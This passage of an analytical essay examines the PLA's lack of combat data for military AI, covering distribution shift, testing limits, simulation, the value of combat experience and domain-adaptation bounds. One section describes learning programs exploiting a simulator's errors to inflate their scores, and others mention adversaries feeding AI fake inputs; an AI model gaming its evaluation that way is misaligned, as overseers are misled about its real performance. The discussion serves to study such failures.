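Exercises could fill some of the gap, but Li Boxia's team and two specialists in electromagnetic equipment, Li Longmei and Jia Zhenzhen, object that they lack the scale and intensity of combat, so a system trained on them may behave differently in a war. Engineers call this problem distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those it meets in use. A neural network learns whatever predicts the right answer in its training data, including patterns that exist only because of how people gathered the data. If airspace rules make the blue force approach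 from the east in every exercise, a network may learn that threats come from the east. It would still score very well in the next exercise, because the blue force would come from the east again. If officers falsified their training records, as the PLA's own inspectors suspected, the network would learn the falsehoods too.

Li Longmei and Jia Zhenzhen also argue that future battles will differ considerably from the conditions in which the PLA gathers its data. This is probably true, but it applies to every military. American records from Iraq and Afghanistan contain little about fleet battles, and if the next war resembles no earlier one, no military has the right data. The PLA would still have learned some useful things about itself from a recent war.

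Even data from a real battle may be hard to use, according to Li Boxia's team. Many AI systems learn from labelled examples, which pair a sensor record with a correct description of what the sensor detected. Suppose a radar track disappears shortly after a missile launch. The missile may have destroyed the aircraft, the aircraft may have dived behind a hill, or the track may have come from a decoy. Someone has to choose the label, often without wreckage to examine. These labelling errors don't cancel out over many examples, because a competent enemy works to produce the same mistake repeatedly.

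This is a good argument, but it partly weakens the complaint that China has no war to learn from. If confusion and deception make the labels on combat data unreliable, armies that have fought recently have less usable data than they seem to, and the PLA is not as far behind them as it appears. Exercises can provide more reliable labels because the organisers know where every aircraft was, and simulations can provide perfect ones, though only for an invented world.

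The most radical objection is that no amount of data could give a weapon combat experience or a full understanding of a battle's complexity. Bresnick cites only one article for this, Zhang Guyue's 2021 paper, which is about AI weapons and the law of war rather than machine learning. Hu Xiaofeng, the PLA wargame designer, has similar doubts.

The strong form of the objection is doubtful. Machine learning has succeeded at many things that people do well but cannot explain, such as recognising a face, because the skill shows in their behaviour. A weaker version is harder to dismiss. A program can learn a veteran's judgment from behaviour only if somebody recorded the behaviour, what the veteran knew at the time, and what happened next. The orders and reports from Cao Bang are unlikely to show when a particular officer began to have doubts, or why.

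### Testing and trust

An army can use a weapon without knowing how its makers trained it if trials show that it works. The Chinese experts think trials of AI will often fail to show this. In a 2021 article in *National Defense Technology*, Niu Yifeng and Wang Chang argue that future wars are too complex and uncertain for anyone to test an autonomous weapon in every possible scenario, so nobody can evaluate it fully. They add that the tests may be dangerous.

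The number of combinations to test grows quickly with each condition that can vary. If a battle varied in only ten ways, such as weather, jamming and the enemy's numbers, and each had five possible settings, there would be about 9.8 million (5¹⁰) combinations. Testing them all at a hundred trials a day would take about 267 years.

No weapon is tested in every combination of conditions, but gaps between tests matter more for a learned system than for a howitzer. Artillery engineers who have fired a gun at 20 and 40 degrees can work out what it will do at 30, because the physics changes smoothly in between. Engineers can't infer a neural network's behavior this way, because it can classify two images correctly and badly misclassify a third that looks almost the same to a person. An adversary can also design inputs to cause such errors.

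Several of the experts in Bresnick's sample also complain that China lacks standards for testing intelligent weapons, and that trials cost too much. Without a shared standard, a buyer cannot compare two manufacturers' claims of 95 per cent recognition, because one may have tested on clear daylight images and the other on images taken through smoke. Other experts want firms to test each component before connecting it to the rest, and then test the whole system. A drone that flies well alone, for example, may still collide with others in a swarm.

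Xue Ying and Fang Chao, of a Tsinghua University laboratory, argue that a system's intelligence is hard to measure and that people will not trust a system whose competence they cannot check. Soldiers who distrust a system may use it badly or leave it switched off. Other writers in the sample fear automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. Poor testing can lead to too little trust or too much, because it leaves operators with no sound basis for deciding how far to rely on the machine.

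But few of the experts think the PLA should do without AI. At least one urges caution in applying it, and many warn that unreliable systems could hit civilians or friendly troops, or start a war by mistake. Most still favour developing the technology because they see it as the PLA's best chance of beating a stronger opponent. Their concerns are a much stronger argument for using AI only where the PLA has tested it than for banning it.

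### Problems every military shares

Bresnick does not compare the two countries systematically but notes that American officials describe many of the same difficulties, including opaque algorithms, vulnerable networks and badly organised data. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Air Force, starts from the fact that an AI system's ability depends on the data used to create it, which traditional testing did not have to account for. In February 2025 the Pentagon's Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering published a guide for testers, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*. Civilian engineers have similar trouble, and *Artificial Intelligence Resilience* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese review concerned with critical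 infrastructure, lists a lack of real scenarios in evaluation among the field's main problems.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT*, Josh Baughman, an analyst at the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, says the US and China both need accurate and precise military data for generative AI. He thinks the PLA may feel this need more acutely because it has no recent combat experience. According to PLA media articles that Baughman read, the available data is poor and hard to interpret, and too few professional users are working with the systems to make them fit for the field. Censorship also limits the data that China's language models can learn from, though Baughman doubts that this matters for purely technical uses.

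Some of the PLA's data shortage comes from poor record-keeping and limited sharing rather than a lack of combat. Two authors at the Dalian Naval Academy, writing about naval gunnery, report that the military still records some data on paper and seldom digitises it. This introduces errors and keeps the data from other units that could train on it. Others say the PLA keeps poor track of what data it owns and shares little between its services. A war would not fix these habits, and if they persisted, the PLA would waste much of what it could learn from one. They are also the easiest problems to fix, since the PLA can digitise its gunnery logs in peacetime.

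The PLA's lack of combat experience matters most for questions that depend on what an opponent would do. The PLA can measure how its own radar performs in rain as well as anyone can, but it has much less evidence for estimating how a hostile air force would try to blind that radar. The United States has not fought an equal at sea since 1945, so its advantage on such questions is smaller than one would expect from its many recent wars.

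### What the proposed remedies would supply

The Chinese experts propose several ways around the shortage of combat data. Each could give a program more to learn from or give its users better evidence that what it learned is true, but often a method does only one of these.

Learning from small samples makes good use of scarce data but does little to make up for its scarcity. One technique the experts mention, Bayesian program learning, starts with assumptions about how examples of a thing arise and uses a few real cases to choose among them. The assumptions matter more when there are fewer cases. Suppose designers believe that a missile gets through jamming half the time, and they give that belief as much weight as a hundred test shots. If two real shots then miss, the estimate falls only to 49 per cent (50 ÷ 102). If they had given the belief the weight of two shots, the estimate would have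 fallen to 25 per cent (1 ÷ 4). Two shots are too few to show which weight was right.

Transfer learning takes a model trained on plentiful data from a related field and adjusts it with a few examples from the new one. A program that already recognises merchant ships in satellite photographs can learn to recognise destroyers from fewer pictures than a program starting from nothing. This should work well for recognising equipment, because a destroyer has much the same outline in war as in peace. It is riskier for predicting behaviour, because merchant captains follow the shortest safe route and broadcast their position, while a destroyer's captain in wartime does neither. Only fresh data from the new field can show whether the transfer worked.

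Synthetic data is the remedy with the most support. Li Boxia's team complained that simulations take time and money, but Zhong, Zhang and Wu (2024), engineers at a PLA unit, built a digital test platform for a piece of equipment and report in *Digital equipment testing in the context of IT-based warfare* that it was quicker and cheaper than traditional trials. Both claims can be true, because a good simulation is expensive to build and check but cheap to run again.

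Zhong's team also used a loop of modelling, testing and verification to make their digital models more credible. Such a loop can supply both training data and evidence, provided its tests use real equipment. Li Boxia's team recommend a similar method, known in China as parallel systems, in which engineers run an artificial version of a system beside the real one and use each to correct the other. In peacetime the real-world data come from firing ranges and exercises, so the method can correct a model of how a gun or a radar behaves but not errors about the enemy.

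Other authors propose writing human knowledge into the machine, for example as a knowledge graph, which is a network of facts such as which radar guides which missile. The program then has less to learn from examples. The graph also helps with trust, because an officer can read it and object to a wrong entry, which nobody can do with the millions of numbers inside a neural network. But agreement with an expert is evidence only to the extent that the expert is right. The planners of 1979, for example, would have entered the eight-to-one ratio into the graph, and their colleagues would have approved it.

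Human-machine teams, in which a person handles the cases that the program doesn't, can supply some training data and some tests. Each time an officer overrules the program, the record becomes a new training example, and if the outcome shows whether the officer was right, it is also a small test of the program. In exercises, however, umpires decide many of those outcomes. The person is also a limited safeguard. PLA-linked scholars have worried in recent years that AI makes errors so unlike human ones that its users won't think to look for them.

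A few authors want the PLA to hire commercial data firms to clean up and process the data it already has. That is worth doing for gunnery logs and radar recordings, but the PLA has little data on how an enemy behaves under fire.

### What has changed since 2022

In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the exercise with more than 100 articles published from January 2024 to July 2025 in 16 journals and PLA news media. They found that scarce and poorly integrated real-world data was still a significant obstacle. They sometimes had only an abstract to work from, and they could not tell which articles mattered most inside the PLA.

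The complaint has become more specific. Papers in RAND's sample describe shortages of data on complex air combat and on underwater environments, where sensors are limited and few datasets exist. RAND's summary hardly mentions the long peace. This may only reflect the sample, because engineers writing about sonar are less likely than strategists to mention the war with Vietnam. If the change is real, it matters, because the PLA can collect sonar recordings in peacetime but cannot collect combat data without fighting. The proposed remedies have changed less and still include wider data collection, synthetic data and methods for small samples, with more attention to common measurement procedures. Wang and colleagues think the best way to get the data is to use AI systems in exercises or combat.

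Worries about deception have also grown more specific. Some PLA analysts in the RAND sample warn that AI will change the fog of war without removing it, because an enemy can feed the machines fake signals, maps and videos. The RAND team found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up decisions and coordinate many unmanned systems, with no concrete applications or published results.

Chinese work on testing has expanded, and much of it confirms that the problem remains open:

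- Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Discussion on the Test of Intelligent Equipment System*, look for new test methods because such systems are complex and show emergence, meaning that the whole behaves in ways its parts do not reveal.
- Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability Simulation Testing and Verification Technologies for Intelligent Systems*, find unsolved problems in modelling missions, in verification and in the simulation platforms themselves.
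- Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration of the Development Trend of Software Support in Intelligent Weapon Systems*, report bottlenecks in adapting weapon software to the battlefield, and propose digital twins, which are continually updated virtual copies of the equipment.

China's flight testers are also working on the problem. *Recent Progress of AI-Based Intelligent Air-Confrontation Technology Test and Verification Framework*, a 2025 review with authors at the Chinese Flight Test Establishment, covers AI for air combat.

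Another proposal is to use AI to help evaluate military AI. Jin and Bao (2026), in *Preliminary exploration of test data analysis technology for intelligent system*, argue that traditional analysis struggles with data from trials of military AI. They suggest combining large language models with causal inference, methods for separating causes from coincidences. Such a system could get more out of each trial, for instance by working out whether fog or jamming made a drone lose its target. It could not supply data from trials that nobody ran, and its users would have to validate the system itself as well as the weapon. Jin and Bao submitted the paper in January 2024 and it appeared in May 2026, an example of how slowly this literature can move.

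Progress on standards has been more visible. In the autumn of 2025 the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, a learned society, issued several that relate to the experts' complaints. *Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems* (2025) sets out an overall process for verification tests. *Technical requirements for reliability of complex intelligent systems* (2025) has companion documents on testability and functional safety. On the civilian side, Huanqiu's *两部门布局人工智能计量能力建设* (2026) reports government guidelines for measuring AI reliability, with plans for shared reference and test datasets.

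None of these is a PLA standard. Chinese military standards form a separate series, and the PLA may have rules for testing AI that outsiders cannot see. The new documents still weaken the claim that China has no standards for testing intelligent systems, at least outside the military. A common procedure is also useful because it makes results comparable, but it doesn't make the test conditions resemble a war. If two laboratories follow the same procedure with the same wrong assumption about enemy jamming, their results will agree, and the agreement won't reveal the error.

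Officials have meanwhile been more enthusiastic than the experts. Guo (2026), in *国防支出首提“智能化”,专家解读*, reports that in March 2026 a PLA spokesman listed intelligentization among defence spending priorities for the first time. The military expert Zhang Junshe told Guo that the work had only just begun. After the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, PLA Daily urged the PLA to integrate AI faster and called the moment a turning point for AI-driven warfare, according to Liu, in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*.

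Baughman predicted that the PLA would not use generative AI more broadly on the battlefield until it could fully trust the technology. The procurement requests that Probasco and colleagues studied show that the PLA did not wait for full trust before ordering decision-support systems, though ordering a prototype commits it to much less than relying on a system in battle. The experts' doubts may still affect which systems the PLA fields and how much authority it gives them.

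## The case that combat experience matters less than supposed

Some analysts doubt that the PLA's lack of combat experience is an important weakness. They think how well an army fights depends mainly on how it trains, promotes and commands, and that a recent war is only one way of learning to do those things. They disagree both with people who want to replace combat experience with simulation and with people who think nothing can replace it, because both groups think the PLA is missing something important.

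Timothy Heath, a China specialist at the American think tank RAND, used three examples in a 2018 essay to argue that combat experience matters less than supposed. German tanks routed American troops new to combat at Kasserine Pass in Tunisia in February 1943, but other inexperienced American troops did well in Vietnam in 1965. Iraq's army had fought Iran for eight years, yet it collapsed when an American-led coalition attacked it in 1991. According to The National Interest's *China's Lack of Military Experience Might Cost It in a Real Fight* (2018), Heath concluded that the PLA's inexperience might not matter very much. He still saw other reasons to doubt that the PLA could use its new weapons well.

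### What the historical examples show

These examples show that an army can win without experience and lose with it, but not how much experience matters. If experience raised an army's chance of winning from 40 to 60 per cent, a large advantage, veteran armies would still lose four wars in ten, and historians could easily find examples. Measuring the effect would take many battles, picked without regard to who won, between forces with similar weapons and numbers. Iraq in 1991 is a poor test because the coalition controlled the air and had much better tanks.

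The American examples also involve more experience than they seem to. The troops who lost at Kasserine were fighting much better by the time the Tunisian campaign ended in May, which suggests that they had learned from combat, although they also had a new commander. In Vietnam, the best-known American success of 1965 was a battalion's defence of a landing zone in the Ia Drang valley. Most of its soldiers had never fought, but its commander had led a company in Korea. The senior American generals in the 1991 Gulf War had served in Vietnam. In both 1965 and 1991, veterans led the inexperienced troops, and the PLA has hardly any veterans left to do the same.

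The PLA writer Zhao Hui made a similar case before Heath in an article for the Chinese navy's newspaper. In the article, which Lyle Goldstein describes in *Fog of War* (The National Interest, 2015), Zhao told readers not to treat the lack of combat experience as a major issue. Zhao also cited Iraq, and added that the British army had fought many colonial wars before 1914 but retreated when it met the Germans. Zhao wrote that the United States had fought about ten wars in twenty years, but against small, weak countries, and therefore attributed American skill to research, innovation, good equipment, efficient command and a sense of urgency. Zhao considered complacency the main danger of a long peace, and thought that realistic exercises and operations such as disaster relief could help to cure it.

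The article was partly meant to raise morale, since Zhao complained that worrying about inexperience inhibits self-confidence. But the example of 1914 is stronger than Zhao made it seem. The German army had not fought a major war for 43 years, almost as long as the PLA has now gone without one. It had trained hard, and its units fought well from the first weeks. Its plan to defeat France quickly nevertheless failed at the Marne in September. The right wing had marched too far from its railheads, while the French moved troops by train to meet it. Staff officers had studied the plan on maps for years without exposing this weakness.

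### Learning from other countries' wars

*Preparing for Great Power Conflict*, a RAND study by Cozad, Gierlack and colleagues (2023), compares how the US and Chinese militaries learn. The US military has mostly learned by fighting. The PLA studies other countries' wars and develops a concept, which it tests and demonstrates before training the whole force to use it. It has studied the US military's organisation, command, logistics and joint operations in this way since the 1990s.

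Cozad and colleagues find advantages on both sides. The PLA has concentrated on one problem, keeping American forces out of China's neighbourhood, while American troops spent much of the period after 2001 fighting insurgents with inferior technology. The US military adapts better and has better training, which it can update as threats change. They also think time favours the United States, because the PLA still has to make massive changes to its command culture.

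No military today has fought a war between major powers with current missiles, satellites and drones. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the American war against Iran have tested many of these systems, but neither has been a direct war between two major powers.

Some experience is still useful whoever the enemy is. An air force that has fought even a weak opponent has kept aircraft flying at a wartime pace, rescued crews and found out which of its reported hits were real. In a report summarised by War on the Rocks, the Pentagon covers four possible campaigns against Taiwan. In all of them, it expects limited combat experience and the difficulties of a recent reorganisation to constrain the PLA's use of cyber and other non-kinetic weapons.

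Armies that study other countries' wars can also choose the lessons they prefer. According to Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026), PLA scholars have concluded from the Iran war that China's modernisation was already on the right track. They may be right, but an army that had lost a battle using the same methods would find that harder to conclude.

The PLA does act on some of what it learns from other countries' wars. Lee and Bondar (2026), in *Learning Without Bleeding*, trace how lessons from the drone war in Ukraine have affected its training, procurement and force structure. *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, also finds the PLA willing to use such lessons to develop unmanned systems, but suggests that institutional inertia could give Taiwan a chance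 to learn faster.

### Topgun and the air war over Vietnam

The effect of training is easier to measure in air combat because the fights are short and the results can be counted. The usual measure is the exchange ratio, the number of enemy aircraft that a force shoots down for each one it loses in air combat. American fighters had a ratio of ten to one in the Korean War but only two to one over Vietnam between 1965 and 1968, according to War on the Rocks. Their crews had prepared to intercept aircraft at long range with radar-guided missiles, but over Vietnam they ended up in turning dogfights, and both the Navy and the Air Force had neglected dogfighting skills.

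In 1968 the US Navy ordered Captain Frank Ault to find out why its air-to-air missiles were performing poorly. His *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* counted almost 600 missiles that Navy and Air Force pilots had fired in combat since June 1965, a record that implied about one kill for every ten firing attempts. Ault's team found several causes. The missiles had many faults, Navy crews fired too few of them in training to learn how to use them, and the crews lacked practice against aircraft unlike their own.

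The Navy responded in March 1969 by opening the Fighter Weapons School, known as Topgun, at Miramar in California. Its instructors flew aircraft that performed like the enemy's fighters. They taught a few experienced crews, who returned to their squadrons and taught the other crews.

After American air strikes on North Vietnam resumed in 1972 following a long pause, the Navy's exchange ratio rose from 2.42 to 12.5, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Topgun Getting It Right*. HistoryNet puts the later figure at 13. A few more losses can sharply lower a ratio this high. Twenty-five victories and two losses, for example, give a ratio of 12.5, and two more losses would halve it. Both accounts say that Topgun was not the only cause of the improvement.

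The Air Force is a rough control group. It fought the same enemy in similar aircraft but put its effort into new technology instead of a comparable school, and its ratio stayed about the same or fell slightly. The comparison is imperfect because the two services flew different missions in different areas. Another HistoryNet article rejects the popular story that Topgun rescued the Navy while North Vietnamese pilots shamed the Air Force, and it calls the comparison with Korea unfair. The size of Topgun's effect is therefore uncertain, but because the Air Force's ratio did not improve, it is hard to attribute all of the Navy's improvement to a weaker enemy.

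Topgun supports the claim that training can replace some experience, since crews who had never met an enemy fighter could learn from those who had. But the Navy knew what to teach, and the instructors knew which aircraft to imitate, because Ault had three years of combat to study. The Navy could also see that the course worked because the air war resumed. The PLA would have to design such a school without a record of its own losses, and it would have no air war in which to check the results.

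Some of Ault's findings did not require a war, however. If the Navy had fired more missiles at manoeuvring targets in peacetime, it would probably have discovered many of the faults before 1965. The PLA can run such trials now if it is willing to use up the missiles and record the misses.

### Heath's explanation of the PLA's weakness

If training and command matter more than experience, the PLA's prospects depend on how well it trains and commands. In a later paper, *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness* (2025), Heath is pessimistic about both and argues that the PLA is still focused on keeping the Communist Party in power, not on preparing for war.

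*The Chinese Military Is Built for Politics, Not Fighting Wars* (Heath, 2026) divides the world's armed forces into two types. A few, including those of the United States and Israel, are "warfighting militaries", which promote on merit, train realistically and prepare to fight capable foreign enemies. Most are "political militaries", whose main job is to protect the government. Their rulers choose commanders for loyalty and divide authority among them to make a coup harder.

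Heath places the PLA firmly among the political militaries. Political commissars share authority with commanders, and Party committees must approve all major command decisions. Troops spend up to 40 per cent of their training time on political study.

Political control, on this account, leaves officers with less professional knowledge because they spend time on ideology. It also divides command, which slows decisions and makes disastrous mistakes more likely. Heath points out that the Red Army suffered enormous losses in the German invasion of 1941, after Stalin had purged most of its professional leadership, and fought better once he demoted the commissars. Saddam Hussein used similar controls before Iraq's wars with Iran and the coalition, which may explain why eight years of fighting Iran helped Iraq so little in 1991. If a ruler promotes officers for loyalty and distrusts those who show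 initiative, the army may make little use of what its soldiers learn in war.

The two categories do not predict results very reliably. Heath acknowledges that the Soviet, German and Japanese armies of the Second World War combined ideological training with real skill. China's army, with its commissars, fought American-led forces to a stalemate in Korea. The Vietnamese army that caused the PLA so much trouble in 1979 also served a communist party. Heath answers that enthusiasm helps irregular troops with simple weapons more than it helps forces with complicated modern equipment. This probably accounts for some of the exceptions, since the Chinese troops in Korea were regulars but lightly equipped, but it does not account for the Red Army of 1944, which had large numbers of modern tanks and aircraft.

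*The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (Tirk, 2026) disputes Heath's view of the PLA's purpose. The People's Armed Police, a separate paramilitary force, now has the main responsibility for suppressing unrest at home, which leaves the PLA freer to prepare for foreign wars. The PLA also uses its operations near Taiwan to practise against real opposing forces, which it calls "using the enemy to train the troops". A 2024 exercise in Tanzania let it practise transporting and supplying a battalion far from China. Tirk expects the 2026 purges to weaken the leadership of large joint operations but to cause little disruption in ordinary fighting units.

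These activities are good evidence of what the PLA is trying to do but weaker evidence of how well it would fight, because the forces it meets near Taiwan do not shoot back. Tirk and Heath may both be right, since an army can prepare seriously for war while its political system makes the preparation less effective.

In *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, Shugart (2026) warns against giving China's shortcomings more weight than the capabilities it has built to overcome them. For example, China uses modified civilian ferries to launch amphibious armoured vehicles, which partly makes up for a shortage of landing ships. Shugart accepts that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan might fail, but does not think the evidence justifies confidence that it would.

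Heath partly concedes this point. In a first clash near Taiwan, China's land-based missiles would do much of the damage, and any country with as many missiles in the same place would pose a similar threat. Heath expects leadership, training and joint operations to matter much more in a long war fought over a wider area. How much experience matters probably varies in the same way. A missile crew attacking an airfield can rely largely on coordinates and procedures from peacetime, while a staff hunting a moving ship has to interpret conflicting reports and decide quickly.

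### What foreign operators have seen

Jones and colleagues' interviews for their study of peace disease provide some evidence about the PLA's behaviour. Foreign pilots and sailors who have met Chinese forces can judge how those forces fly and handle their ships, but not how they would coordinate a large strike under fire. Jones and colleagues also chose to examine weaknesses because most other studies concentrate on the PLA's strengths, so their list is not a balanced assessment of the whole force. They stress that any military, including the American one, would face serious difficulties in a war between major powers.

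Several of the weaknesses they identify support Heath's explanation. A commander and a commissar must agree on decisions, which could limit initiative and slow the response to an attack. Corruption may have left units with defective weapons, false maintenance records and false certificates of proficiency. A war might expose these problems, but experience alone would not remove the incentives that cause them.

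Jones and colleagues do not dismiss combat experience, however. *China’s military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons* (Ma, 2026) quotes their judgment that the Chinese air force's knowledge of war is "more theoretical" than that of many other air forces. The Chinese air force last shot down a manned aircraft in 1967. Interviews by Jones and colleagues indicated that it is far better at hitting stationary targets than moving ones. They also describe a culture in which one mistake can end a career, and cite Chinese studies that criticise heavily scripted pilot training as "nanny-style".

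Politics and inexperience are hard to separate here. Officers who fear punishment for mistakes will prefer scripted exercises, and a long peace lets them avoid finding out what the scripts leave out. Heath suggests that a reformed PLA might demote the commissars, reduce political study and promote on merit, but thinks it would probably also provoke a small clash with a neighbour to test the changes. So even Heath expects a PLA that took fighting seriously to want some evidence from combat.

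Xi seems to be moving in the opposite direction from the reforms Heath describes. According to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The People's Liberation Army* (2026), he sees poor leadership and training as symptoms of insufficient political education, and his remedy is more of it. The paper warns that this could produce a military unable to give its political leaders frank advice. Some Chinese military researchers want the PLA to adopt mission command, in which a commander sets the goal and lets subordinates decide how to reach it. RAND's *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command* (2026) finds that mission command conflicts with Beijing's preference for centralised political control.

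### What this view implies for AI

If institutions matter more than experience, the PLA could do much of its AI validation in peacetime. It could fire missiles at manoeuvring drones through heavy jamming and count the hits. It could let blue force commanders try to defeat a program in ways its designers had not expected. It could also give independent testers the authority to reject a system, and could protect officers who report failures. These measures would produce evidence from outside simulations.

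Good combat data would not help a military that used it badly. The US Navy and Air Force fought the same enemy over Vietnam, but only the Navy set up a school like Topgun in response. The PLA's culture of punishing mistakes could make its data even less useful by encouraging units to hide failures. Suppose a targeting program fails in 20 of every 100 trials, and units report half of those failures as successes. Headquarters will see a failure rate of 10 per cent, however many trials it orders.

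Slow approval also limits how much AI can speed up dynamic targeting. Suppose a staff needs ten minutes to find a mobile missile launcher, and the commander and commissar need another ten to approve a strike. A program that finds the launcher in one minute reduces the total from 20 minutes to 11, but the launcher will still escape if it moves after ten. To strike sooner, the PLA would have to shorten the approval or delegate the decision, for example to a junior officer or the program. Its leaders have been reluctant to delegate authority even to people.

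Testing AI well also requires capable staff. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not 10 Feet Tall* reports RAND research by Mark Cozad and Jennie Wenger, who found that the PLA has struggled to attract top talent, particularly from China's best universities. An evaluator who doesn't understand a program well will have trouble designing tests that make it fail.

Even excellent institutions can't learn everything about an enemy before a war, as the German plan of 1914 showed, so how quickly a military corrects its mistakes would matter a great deal. Heath told Task & Purpose that the PLA might be able to learn from its early mistakes in a war with the United States. Its AI systems could improve too, if units reported failures promptly and engineers had the authority to change the software. Cozad and colleagues consider the ability to adapt one of the American military's main advantages over the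 PLA.

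## Whether a combat simulation can be validated without a war

The PLA wants to find the errors in its AI before a war, but in peacetime it has no combat to compare its simulators with. Supporters of simulation tend to treat this as an engineering problem that effort and money will solve, while the most pessimistic Chinese experts treat it as nearly insoluble. Which view is right depends on the military task.

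### Why a simulator cannot check itself

Developers can test an AI in the simulator where it trained by generating, say, 10,000 new battles and counting how many it wins. The result shows how well the AI learned the simulator's rules and can expose faults such as memorising the training battles, but it cannot reveal errors in the rules. If the programmers gave the enemy's radar too short a range, every test battle repeats the error, and an AI that keeps its aircraft just outside that range will pass even though the real radar could detect them.

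Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, warned analysts at RAND and elsewhere not to test a system by treating its own model as true. This gives the system "the easiest possible test", because the model always satisfies the system's assumptions, which may not hold in the real world.

Learning programs tend to exploit a simulator's errors, which also inflates their scores. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this inflation simulation optimisation bias. They prove that the best score an optimiser finds in a limited set of simulations is, on average, at least as high as the best score possible across the full range of conditions. This holds even if the simulator's errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic.

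Suppose ten tactics would each win half of their real battles. The simulator's estimate of each win rate has a separate random error, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. If an AI picks the tactic with the best simulated record, that tactic will appear to win about 65 per cent of the time, on average. With a thousand such tactics to choose from, the figure rises to about 82 per cent. The chosen tactic would still win only half of its real battles, so searching more tactics makes the simulated score more misleading.

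Muratore and colleagues reduce the bias by varying the simulator's settings during training, so that the AI cannot rely on any one of them. They used this method to train controllers for two laboratory balancing devices, which then worked on the real hardware without further training. But the method assumes that the real settings lie within the range the engineers chose. Engineers can set sensible limits on friction or mass much more easily than on what an enemy might think of.

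Designers of military AI still rely on tests inside simulators. *IFPV* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents write operational plans and then test them against an opponent in a customised world model, and calls this process "trustworthy verification". This is better than asking a language model whether a plan sounds plausible, and it could catch a plan that would leave forces without fuel. But the test shows only that a plan works in the world model, so a plan can pass and still fail in a war if the model is wrong about the enemy.

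### What learning theory can guarantee

Mathematicians have studied the general problem of training a program in one setting and using it in another. The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers programs that sort things into two classes, such as real missile launchers and decoys. With simulation as the training setting and war as the setting of use, the result is:

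*W*(*h*) ≤ *S*(*h*) + ½*d* + *λ*

Here *h* is the rule the program learned, *W*(*h*) is its error rate in war and *S*(*h*) is its error rate in simulation. The number *d* measures how much the situations in war differ from the simulated ones. The last term, *λ* (lambda), is the lowest sum of the two error rates that any single rule achieves. In words, the error rate in war is at most the error rate in simulation, plus half the difference between the settings, plus that lowest sum. The full theorem adds a margin for estimating *d* from a limited sample, and the margin shrinks as the sample grows.

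The proof compares *h* with the best joint rule, *h*\*. In war, *h*'s error rate is at most *h*\*'s error rate plus the rate at which the two rules disagree. By the definition of *d*, their disagreement rate is at most ½*d* higher in war than in simulation. In simulation, they disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most *S*(*h*) + *S*(*h*\*). Therefore *W*(*h*) is at most *S*(*h*) + ½*d* + *S*(*h*\*) + *W*(*h*\*), where the last two terms add up to *λ*.

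Developers can measure *S*(*h*) by running the simulator. They can estimate *d* from unlabelled recordings. Roughly, they train a second program to tell simulated recordings from real ones, and if it cannot, *d* is small. Estimating *λ* requires labelled examples from war, because *λ* includes how often a rule is wrong in war.

Suppose every vehicle that transmits radar signals in the simulator is a real launcher. In the war, the enemy puts identical transmitters on decoys, so that one in five transmitting vehicles is a decoy. The wartime recordings look just like the simulated ones, so *d* is zero, but the right answer has changed for one recording in five. Any rule must get those recordings wrong in either the simulation or the war, so *λ* is at least 20 per cent. A program with a 1 per cent error rate in simulation would then be wrong in war between 19 and 21 per cent of the time, and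 nobody could detect this from unlabelled recordings, however many they had.

Ben-David and colleagues focus mainly on cases where *λ* is small. That is reasonable for one of their examples, a spam filter moved from one group of email users to another, because people mostly agree about what counts as spam. But an enemy who uses decoys is trying to make *λ* large.

The theorem also shows why a more realistic-looking simulator may not help much. More realistic terrain and sensor noise can lower *d* without changing *λ*. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that reducing the difference between two sets of data may not be enough if no rule does well on both. The PLA would struggle to estimate even *d* for an actual war, because it has no recordings of its present sensors in combat, labelled or not.

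Some later bounds avoid *λ* but still require information about the real setting. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) discusses a bound that replaces *λ* with a measure of how often the correct rule for one setting fails in the other. Measuring that also requires knowing the right answers in war. For programs that make a sequence of decisions, as a simulated commander does, *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a bound that depends on the maximum difference, in any situation, between the simulator and reality in rewards and in the effects of actions. The bound can't provide any assurance unless that maximum is known.

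A few real examples are valuable, however. Ben-David and colleagues also studied training on a mix of plentiful simulated data and scarce real data. If the real examples have a weight *α* between 0 and 1, the part of the bound that comes from the mismatch between the settings shrinks to (1 − *α*)(½*d* + *λ*). Relying heavily on a small sample introduces other errors, so the best weight depends on how many real examples there are and how much the settings differ.

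### How much a clean test record proves

Testers who have seen no failures can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If a system fails with probability *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives a value very close to 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who might think a new operation is safe because they have not yet had a disaster with it.

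Suppose a missile-defence AI has a perfect record in 3,000 simulated trials and 30 live trials, and has never been in combat. The 95 per cent upper limits on its failure rate are:

- about 0.1 per cent in the simulator (3/3,000)
- about 10 per cent in the conditions of the live trials (3/30)
- 100 per cent in combat, because with no trials the data rule nothing out.

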